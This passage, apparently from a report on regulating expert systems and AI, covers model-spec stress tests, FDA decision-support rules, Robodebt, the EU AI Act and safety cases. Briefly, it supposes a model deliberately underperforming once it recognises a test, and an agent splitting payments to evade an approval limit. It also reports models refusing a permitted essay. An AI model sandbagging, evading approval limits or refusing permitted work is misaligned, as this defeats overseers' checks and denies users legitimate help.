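Researchers have since applied the method to transformers that do related mathematical tasks and modular addition, the clock arithmetic that Nanda and colleagues studied. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that these proofs gave meaningful guarantees, and that more detailed explanations gave better guarantees. According to the paper, the main bottleneck for larger models is the difficulty of writing the proofs, which people have so far done by hand. The paper also suggests building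 proofs on crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but share features across layers. Coding agents may soon write much of these proofs, as Vibecheck suggests, but they would still need explanations that leave much less of the network unexplained.

### Model specifications as rule bases

Developers of language models have started writing rules again, in model specifications. People can read these for conflicts and gaps, as they did with rule bases. But the specifications are in ordinary language, so a program like ONCOCIN's checker cannot compare "assume best intentions" with a rule about dangerous information.

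Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such problems by observing where models disagree. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". Language models then wrote requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs.

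After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had over 300,000 scenarios. They collected answers from 12 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and used another model to score each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. They measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models differed substantially.

The researchers then tested whether disagreement pointed to faults in a specification. They used five OpenAI models and OpenAI's specification, which they considered the only detailed one public at the time. Three models from different companies judged each answer against the full document. An answer failed if most judges either found that it broke the specification or could not tell whether it did.

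| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models passed | All five models failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Those with high disagreement among the 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Those with high disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five models respond in very different ways and every response fails, the document may not allow any response. Failures by all five were about 13 times as common where OpenAI's models disagreed most (9.7%) as where they disagreed least (0.7%). Some of the cases the researchers read looked like conflicts in ONCOCIN's sense. For example, when a request for information could serve either research or harm, answering it broke a safety rule and refusing it broke the rule to assume best intentions.

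The study also found gaps in the specification. One user asked how to build tools for self-defence. All five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed every answer, although some were clearly more helpful, and the specification had no rule that distinguished between them.

The judges often disagreed about what the specification meant. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, and overall agreement beyond chance was only moderate (a kappa of 0.42). For example, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the curriculum because everything in it was true, while another failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it misleading. ONCOCIN's team never had this problem, because a rule that set a dose of 250 milligrams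 had only one reading. But when a passage of the specification divides the judges, its authors should probably rewrite it.

This method cannot always show whether a rule is flawed or the models failed to follow it. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification permits essays from any point of view and includes a similar example about a tobacco company. Zhang and colleagues see a tension between principles here, but the models may have failed to follow a fairly clear instruction.

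A model may not follow its specification, even if the specification is perfectly consistent. ONCOCIN's engine ran the same rules that the checker read, so correcting a rule changed the program's behaviour directly. A specification influences a model through training, which may not have the intended effect. In 23.9% of the scenarios drawn from the whole set, at least one of the five models failed. The scenarios were deliberately difficult and newer models may do better, but developers still have to test each model against the specification.

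### Putting written rules around a model

A developer can also check a model's answers against written rules before anyone sees them, without changing the model. Lenat and Marcus proposed using Cyc this way. Since 2025, Amazon has sold a narrower version called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company policy that someone has translated into formal logic.

Suppose a company offers parental leave to full-time employees after 12 months. A part-time employee who joined 14 months ago asks the company's chatbot about leave, and it answers that they qualify. A language model translates the exchange into three statements: full-time is false, months of service is 14, and qualifies is true. Under the formal policy, an employee qualifies only if full-time is true and months of service is at least 12. A logic program finds the contradiction, and the system can block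 the answer.

The logic is reliable, but the language model may make mistakes in translation. If it records someone who works 35 hours a week as part-time when the company counts that as full-time, the system will block a correct answer. Lenat and Marcus had similar trouble when GPT-3 translated English for Cyc.

This kind of checking also brings back the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Somebody has to decide how many hours count as full-time and whether service at a subsidiary counts towards the 12 months, questions the policy's author may never have considered. A language model can draft the rules with little human effort, as GPT-4 did with legislation, but a person who knows the policy has to review them at the start and after every policy change, much as DEC's staff had to keep revising XCON.

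In return, the developers get a set of rules that all the old checks work on. A program can find two rules that give different qualifying periods, or report that no rule covers employees on temporary contracts. The set is also much smaller than one that had to do the whole job, because the language model handles the conversation and the rules cover only the points where a mistake would matter.

Rules about actions are often easier to apply than rules about answers. An AI agent that pays invoices has to enter the amount and the recipient in fixed fields, so a program can read them directly. A company might require a person's approval for any payment over $1,000 to a new recipient, and the rule would apply however the agent reached its decision. SRI's check on aircraft loading worked the same way. But the agent could still make five $900 payments to the same new recipient unless the company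 also limited the total.

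## How were expert systems regulated, and does that approach suit learned models?

A limit on payments works no matter how an agent decides to pay, but regulators of expert systems mostly relied on a qualified person to review a program's advice and reject it if it was wrong. Regulators of medical software in the United States have long used this approach, and they have repeatedly had to decide what that person needs to see.

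### The doctor as the safeguard

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include programs that help with diagnosis or treatment. In a 1987 draft policy, revised in 1989, it proposed to exempt most medical expert systems from most requirements. A program would qualify if its advice passed through "competent human intervention" before it could affect a patient. The FDA took a similar view of programs that store and retrieve information as textbooks and journals do. *Genetic database software as medical devices* (Thorogood, Touré and colleagues, 2018) describes that position as long-standing.

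The draft depended on the doctor being competent, but not on the program giving readable reasons. A doctor who knows the usual dose of a drug can reject a wrong dose without seeing how the program arrived at it. MYCIN could print the rule behind its advice, but a program that printed only a drug's name would apparently have qualified too.

The policy never became final. According to Scrip's *US FDA readies to put fingerprints on mobile medical apps*, regulators decided that a single policy for all medical software was impractical because the technology was quickly growing more complex. While planning a replacement, they considered sorting programs by criteria including how serious the disease was, how much time there was to use the information and how clear the algorithm was.

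In mid-1996 the FDA called for discussion, and a consortium of organisations for medical informatics, nursing, health records and medical libraries responded with the proposals presented in *Recommendations for Responsible Monitoring and Regulation of Clinical Software Systems* (Miller and Gardner, 1997). It proposed four categories of risk, each with its own level of oversight. The FDA would concentrate on programs that posed the highest risk and left little opportunity for competent human intervention. Hospitals would set up software oversight committees, partly modelled on the boards that review research on patients, to supervise most of the rest.

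Local oversight made sense for rule bases. For example, a committee at another hospital could have replaced the Stanford figures in MYCIN's drug rules. A committee could not edit a neural network's weights this way, but it could test the network on its own hospital's patients. The X-ray network's worse performance at a third hospital is a good reason to run such tests.

### Two kinds of evidence in 1998

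Some programs had to go through FDA review before sale. The agency's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (1998) explains what reviewers should look for, and a short appendix treats expert systems and neural networks separately.

Somebody should verify the facts in an expert system's knowledge base and analyse its rules for contradictions, much as ONCOCIN's checker did. Every conclusion should come with the reasoning that led to it, so that the user can judge whether it is sound and whether the program overlooked another line of reasoning. MYCIN already did much of this in the 1970s.

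The FDA considered neural networks "difficult (if not impossible) to qualify" by traditional software engineering, because training examples rather than strict specifications determine their behaviour. It therefore asked designers to justify their choice of network and data, explain how they avoided overtraining, and test the network on additional data. They should also check that the network had not learned "a particular peculiarity of the training set", the same fault that researchers found in the pneumonia network 20 years later. Users should see the raw data next to the output so that they could compare the two.

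The appendix was only informative, and the guidance as a whole was not binding. Its two lists still describe the main choice regulators face, which is whether to ask for reasons a person can follow or for evidence that the system works.

### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

Congress made the first option part of the law in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) points out that some of them had arguably never been subject to FDA regulation. A program that supports clinical decisions must meet four conditions to be excluded:

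1. It does not process medical images, or signals from instruments.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published studies.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health-care professional.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition is stricter than the one in the 1980s draft, which required only that a doctor be able to judge the advice. The software must now also supply something to review.

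The FDA first published its final interpretation in 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it added conditions not in the statute. The agency issued a revision on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which contains a minor correction.

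The revision is more lenient about programs that give a single answer. The FDA still reads the third condition as excluding software that issues a specific directive, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. In one of its examples, which is close to MYCIN's task, a program recommends a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

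MYCIN would probably not have been exempt from regulation, even with its readable rules. The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. Choosing drugs for acute meningitis, MYCIN's task in its best-known test, is such a decision.

### How the test treats opaque models

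For less urgent decisions, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, what data they used, and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and point out anything missing. These recommendations apply even if the program is complex or secret. The FDA includes "AI/ML techniques" in its list of acceptable methods, so a learned model does not automatically fail.

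One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, having learned from 100,000 cases at ten clinics. Its labelling describes its purpose, users and overall performance, and the decision is not urgent, but the program is still a regulated device for three reasons. The doctor cannot tell which information it took from the patient's record. The developer has not disclosed enough about the data to show whether the results apply to other patients. Nothing identifies the main variables behind a particular recommendation.

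Another example fails the test even though it uses no opaque model. It ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies, but does not give the doctor the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. The test therefore concerns disclosure more than the type of program, and a rule base with undisclosed sources could also fail it.

A developer whose software fails this test can still sell it, but must meet the FDA's requirements for devices, which may include showing before sale that it is safe and effective. In effect, developers can give either doctors a basis to review or the FDA evidence to assess. This is a reasonable arrangement, but it has two weaknesses when the software is a language model.

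The "basis" of a recommendation can mean the evidence that supports it or the process that produced it. In MYCIN, the printed rule served as both. A language model can recommend a dose and cite a guideline that supports it. If the guideline does support the dose, it hardly matters to the patient whether the model used it. But no guideline exists for a pattern learned from 100,000 mammograms, so the doctor depends on the program's account of which variables mattered. The FDA sets no test of whether such an account matches how the program reached its result, and researchers can't yet guarantee that it does for large models.

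The other weakness is that the statute depends on what the software is intended to do, and doctors may not review anything. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, and notes that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation in practice. It does not generally ask how often users catch a wrong one. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, says that putting a person nominally in charge is not enough if they can't reliably detect errors, lack the time to question outputs or receive too many of them. The apartment-price experiments suggest that even an accurate explanation may not help.

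### Licensing a model like a doctor

In August 2026 the FDA began to consider a different approach for generative AI, including language models, in a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper does not change any policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises the FDA's proposals.

The FDA would rate each function on two scales. One is how much the software does, from offering information, through directing or taking action under supervision, to acting alone. The other is how much harm a wrong output could cause. Developers would then show a model's competence through a process based on medical training and licensing. They would test its knowledge and safety on benchmarks, then check it clinically, perhaps by running it on real cases without influencing care or by having clinicians judge its answers. Regulators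 might also accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

This approach does not require anyone to read the model's reasoning. But a licensing examination works for doctors partly because people who pass it tend to have other abilities that it does not test. Language models have uneven abilities, so a pass is weaker evidence that a model has those other abilities. Clinicians who judge a model's answers will also disagree with one another, as MYCIN's judges did.

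Lenz observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. The paper does not explain the earlier step, how developers should write the requirements from which they derive a passing score. Rushby made much the same complaint about expert systems in 1988. Lenz also doubts that the FDA will accept later monitoring as a substitute for earlier evidence, because it has been reluctant to do so with other devices.

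### Detailed guidance that bound nobody

Other US agencies published much more technical advice on expert systems in the 1990s. The most elaborate was NUREG/CR-6316 (1995), which came out of the same nuclear industry project as the SAIC study of planted faults. It bases the choice of checks on the system's stage of development, the part under examination (such as the rule base or the inference engine), and how strict the checking has to be, which depends on the system's complexity and the consequences of failure. For each combination, it lists which methods to use and in what order, what skills the checkers need, and when to accept or reject the system.

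The Federal Highway Administration's handbook was for engineers who built expert systems for jobs such as planning road repairs. It recommended dividing a large rule base into parts small enough to check completely. Engineers would show that each part was complete and consistent and met its specification, then show that the parts worked together. In 1996 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on checking health-care software, with a section on knowledge-based systems. NIST asked developers to trace every requirement through the design and code to a test.

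None of these documents was binding. Contractors write the NUREG/CR reports, and the nuclear regulator publishes its binding requirements elsewhere. The highway handbook and the NIST guidance were reference works. A customer could have written any of them into a contract, but French and colleagues had found that many developers had no written requirements to trace.

Some of this advice, such as matching the strictness of checks to the consequences of failure, would suit learned models with little change. That practice is now standard, and the FDA's two scales are a version of it. The methods for examining a rule base are less useful for learned models, because nobody can divide a network's weights into parts and show that each part is complete.

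### A product or a service?

The threat of lawsuits might have forced developers to check their systems even if regulation did not. Lawyers in the 1980s disagreed about how strong that threat was, because it depended on whether a program's advice counted as a product or a service.

Under American law, somebody injured by a defective product can usually recover damages from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, a rule called strict liability, while somebody injured by bad professional advice normally has to prove that the adviser failed to take reasonable care. A medical expert system resembled both a product and an adviser. Its developer sold identical copies, could spread the cost of injuries across all the buyers, and was better placed than a patient to find faults, which are standard reasons for strict liability. But the system gave advice, which no manufacturer can guarantee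 to be right, and a doctor decided whether to follow it.

Courts had almost no cases about medical software, so lawyers argued from analogies. In the early 1980s, courts treated aeronautical charts as products after crashes that involved faulty ones. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to do the same for an encyclopaedia of mushrooms, after some readers picked and ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The judges saw a chart as a tool like a compass, but saw the book as a set of ideas. They suggested in passing that software that failed to do its job might be a product.

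Readable rules mattered for liability because an injured patient had to show what was wrong. If a mistyped number in ONCOCIN had doubled a patient's dose, a lawyer could have found the rule and asked who wrote it. A neural network may contain no identifiable mistake, which makes carelessness harder to prove and strict liability more important to the injured person. The European Union (EU) has chosen strict liability in its new product liability directive, which covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

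*Where Does Responsibility Lie?* finds that in Australia the clinician's independent judgement still helps to shield developers from regulators' attention. Health-care providers increasingly object to this arrangement. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October 2026 provider groups were lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Their argument is stronger for opaque models, because a doctor can hardly take responsibility for reasoning that nobody can inspect.

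### Robodebt: a rule that anyone could read

An Australian welfare scheme showed that readable rules do not guarantee that anyone will be held responsible. From 2015 the government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It was not an expert system, and its central rule was simple. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight of the year.

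The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. Suppose somebody earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. The rule would spread their annual income of A$26,000 evenly, treating them as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 when they earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100 (a simplified version of the real test), the system would calculate an overpayment of A$450 for each of those 13 fortnights and demand A$5,850 from a person who owed nothing.

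Staff had used averaging before, but usually as a last resort after asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, the system notified people of the discrepancy, and they had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they did not respond or could not find the payslips, the system generally applied the average.

Many people could see the fault, and several reported it. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging was not consistent with the law, but the proposal to the cabinet left this out. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions ruled repeatedly that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with debts could not cite them. The national ombudsman also investigated that year but did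 not settle whether the scheme was legal.

The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court. By then it had demanded about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been unfair and illegal, and that officials had misled the ombudsman.

The rule's simplicity eventually helped people challenge it. Lawyers could compare it with the statute, and a person with payslips could show that it was wrong without an expert witness. A learned model that predicted debts from tax records would have been harder to challenge. But although the rule was easy to read, the people who understood it had no power to stop the scheme, and those with that power expected large savings from it. An independent body with access to the legal advice and authority to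 suspend the scheme could have ended it years earlier. A routine check of a few hundred debts against real payslips could also have done so, and it would have worked equally well on an opaque model.

### Rule-based systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers expert systems as well as learned models. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate an output. The accompanying text lists two ways of doing this: machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which infer from knowledge that people have encoded. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission gave early medical expert systems as an example of the second approach, so MYCIN would count as AI under the Act.

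Robodebt probably would not count as an AI system under the EU AI Act, which is not meant to cover systems that only carry out operations automatically under rules written by people. The Act covers an inference engine that chains hundreds of rules but not Robodebt's division of annual income by 26, although the division did far more harm. The Act lists AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits as high-risk, so a version of Robodebt that used machine learning would have faced the Act's strictest duties short of a ban, which a government could avoid by choosing a cruder method.

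Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, keep automatic records, and test for accuracy. They must also document the system's general logic, main design choices and training data, but they do not have to make every rule readable. People overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

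EU law on medical devices also gives less weight to the doctor's review than American law does. The FDA does not treat a program as a device merely because it warns a doctor about drug interactions or allergies, as long as the doctor can review the basis for the warning. According to Thorogood and colleagues, the EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that software is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses.

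The Act's duties start in stages. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026, with another year for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards developers were supposed to follow were not ready.

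### Safety cases in place of readable rules

Nobody can write down in advance what a general-purpose model should do in every situation, so rules for the most capable models, known as frontier models, rely on other kinds of evidence. The AI Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess large-scale risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary EU code of practice from 2025 adds evaluation by outsiders, with some exceptions. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise the results and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to use any.

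Some researchers and governments want developers to go further and write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and rail. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them.

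A developer might claim, for example, that a model cannot help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. The developer could argue that a model with this ability would solve at least some of a set of simpler hacking tasks, and show that its model solved none. Writing the argument down helps critics find its weaknesses. The tasks may be a poor substitute for a real attack, the testers may not have got the model's best performance, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Once a model starts to solve the tasks, the developer can no longer rely on this argument and has to show instead that safeguards will prevent misuse.

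Traditional safety cases relied on fixed specifications and well-understood parts. Lee and colleagues argue that AI breaks these assumptions, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. A company that builds on another firm's model may also end up with an outdated safety case if the model changes without notice. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar method for the US Defense Department and makes approval depend on continued monitoring and repeated checks.

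The argument for this shift is that being able to read a system's rules was never enough to show that it was safe. DEC's staff could read every rule in R1 and still had to correct many of its configurations. A safety case can combine any available evidence, including test results, formal proofs about small components, limits on what an agent may do, and readings of a model's internal activity. It also makes the developer responsible for showing that the system is safe, whereas the FDA's exemption leaves much of the work of finding mistakes to the doctor.

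The main objection to safety cases is that the developer writes the argument and wants it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but the official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote it had missed the danger, partly because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. Outside testing partly addresses this problem if the testers have enough access and do not depend on the developer for future work. Regulators also need staff who can recognise a weak argument, which is harder than checking that a document exists.

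A safety case also justifies a system as a whole, which is little help to someone with a complaint about one decision. If a model were right about 99% of debts, its developer might reasonably argue it was safe to use with human review. Someone whose debt was wrong would still need to know which income figure the government had used and how to correct it. For decisions like these, an agency can keep the calculation in written rules and use a learned model only to choose which files staff examine.
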